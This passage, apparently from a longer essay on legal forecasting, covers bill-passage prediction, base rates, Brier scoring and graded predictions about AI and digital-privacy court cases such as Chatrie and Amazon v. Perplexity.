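Nay (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, studied nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (3.6%) became law. Predicting that every bill would fail would therefore have been right more than 96% of the time. Nay's model estimated a probability for each bill, which is more useful. When a bill was new, facts such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party were more informative than its text, but once Congress had amended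 it, the text was the better predictor.

At least one bill on a subject can be likely to pass even when each bill is unlikely to. Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills on companion chatbots and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real bills aren't independent, because states copy one another and face the same lobbyists, but a forecaster could still have been confident in January 2026 that some state would pass a chatbot law while being doubtful about any particular bill.

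### Why a category is harder than a result

All the court studies above predict whether judges will affirm or reverse. Those forecasts have only two possible outcomes, a known base rate and a case already on the calendar. Forecasts of whether courts will treat an AI company as a bank, a post office or a travel agent have none of these advantages. The case may never be brought, the court may decide it on another ground, or the judges may choose a category that no forecaster considered.

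Each condition added to a forecast also lowers its probability. A forecaster who is 70% sure that an appeals court will reverse, and gives the user's preferred category a 40% chance if it does, should put the chance of both at 28%. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the lawyers argued at length about whose authorization counted, but the panel decided the appeal on who had "accessed" the site. Many people could have predicted that Perplexity would win without predicting the reason, which is what matters to the next developer.

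Base rates can also support opposite predictions. *The Supreme Court's Fourth Amendment Scorecard* reports that Fourth Amendment claims succeeded in slightly less than one in four of the cases the Court fully considered, and that the Court reversed the lower court in the vast majority of the Fourth Amendment cases it took. The first figure suggested that Okello Chatrie would lose his Fourth Amendment claim, but the second suggested that he would win, because he had lost in the lower court. Both figures were correct, so a forecaster had to decide which group of cases to compare his with.

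### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a forecast with a probability is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The score is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose two lawyers each predict that a judge will order disclosure in three cases, but the judge orders it only in the first two.

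| Lawyer | First case (ordered) | Second case (ordered) | Third case (refused) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 70%, 70%, 60% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Bold: 95% each time | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3025 |

Both lawyers were right twice and wrong once. The bold one scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time, because a confident mistake carries a heavy penalty under the formula.

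A forecaster's score means little without a baseline. Someone who gave every bill in Nay's sample a 3.6% chance would score about 0.035, which looks excellent but shows no skill, so forecasters should be judged by whether they beat that score.

### Predictions about AI and digital cases, graded

Lawyers seldom attach probabilities to their public predictions, so most of the predictions below can be graded only roughly. They can't be given Brier scores, because an incorrect prediction that something was "likely" would score 0.36 if the word meant 60% and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

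| Prediction | What had happened by December 5, 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, February 2023: Section 230 does not protect AI-written text | No decision clearly extending it to such text, and no appellate ruling | Unresolved, leaning right |
| Kerr, April 2026: the justices would reject a total ban on geofence warrants | The Court found a search and left the warrant's validity open | Unresolved; general impression wrong |
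| Bloomberg Law, June 2026: the panel was sceptical of Perplexity | Perplexity won in August | Wrong if read as a forecast |
| A critic of *Heppner*, 2026: other courts were unlikely to repeat it | Most rulings went the other way, but one followed it | Wrong if taken literally, partly right on the trend |

While questioning a lawyer in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch supposed that a system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. People have quoted this as a forecast ever since, but he offered it as a premise for a question. Its grade is "leaning correct" because AI companies have mostly avoided relying on Section 230 for generated text.

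Kerr is among the most cited scholars on digital searches, and CyberScoop reported that he had filed a brief on the government's side in *Chatrie*. On the day of the argument, Kerr (2026), in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument*, judged it "a good morning for the government" overall. He expected the justices to reject the argument that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional, and told CyberScoop that he thought they would say such warrants can be lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court did neither and sent that issue back to the Fourth Circuit. On the issue it did decide, six justices ruled against the government. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the result "a surprising opinion". His narrow prediction about geofence warrants may still prove correct, but his overall impression of the argument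 was a poor guide to the ruling.

Reason (2026) was more careful the day after the argument and considered the exact outcome probably too close to predict. Treated as a 50% forecast that the Court would find a search, this scores 0.25, which is better than a confident forecast that turned out wrong. CyberScoop's own reporter warned that predicting a decision from the justices' questions is "famously fraught". Studies of the Supreme Court have found that the side asked more questions tends to lose, so the questions carry some information. But a judge may also press the side she favours, to test an argument she means to use.

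Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described a sceptical panel that pushed back on the claim that Comet's agent gained authorization through its users. It also reported that the judges struggled with both sides' arguments. Eight weeks later the panel ruled for Perplexity without accepting the claim about authorization. The report was apparently accurate, but readers who inferred from it that Perplexity would lose were wrong. McCarthy came closer, having called the trial judge's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" before the Ninth Circuit vacated it, though that was a criticism of the ruling rather than a prediction that it would be reversed.

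The *Heppner* critic thought Judge Rakoff had clearly erred. Most later rulings have protected users' AI materials as work product, which fits the critic's prediction, but a Massachusetts judge followed *Heppner*. The prediction also didn't distinguish work product from attorney-client privilege, and no later ruling has squarely rejected Rakoff's separate conclusion on privilege. The critic also expected higher courts to take an interest, but no appeals court has ruled yet.

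The table omits one prediction that did well. In 2011 Kerr wrote that *Davis* would slow the development of Fourth Amendment law, and 15 years later he found that it had. But he gave no number or deadline, and he checked the result himself.

A list like this one cannot show how good legal forecasters are, because people remember a forecast when the case becomes famous or the outcome is a surprise. Embarrassing misses are therefore overrepresented, as are lucky hits that their authors mention later, while routine forecasts that came true are rarely remembered. A forecaster's apparent accuracy also depends on which statement is graded. Just before the argument in *Chatrie*, Kerr (2026), in *Links to My Posts on Chatrie v. United States*, listed 14 of his own posts about the case and its issues since 2022. In one, from April 14, he raised the possibility of a narrow resolution, and in another,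 from April 24, he discussed how difficult the search question was. A grader could make his record look better or worse by choosing which post to score.

The 2002 forecasting contest avoided this problem by collecting a prediction for every case on the calendar before the argument and counting every prediction. Doing the same for AI would mean naming the forecasters and the questions first, recording a probability and a deadline for each question, and scoring all of them, including those that turn out to be boring.
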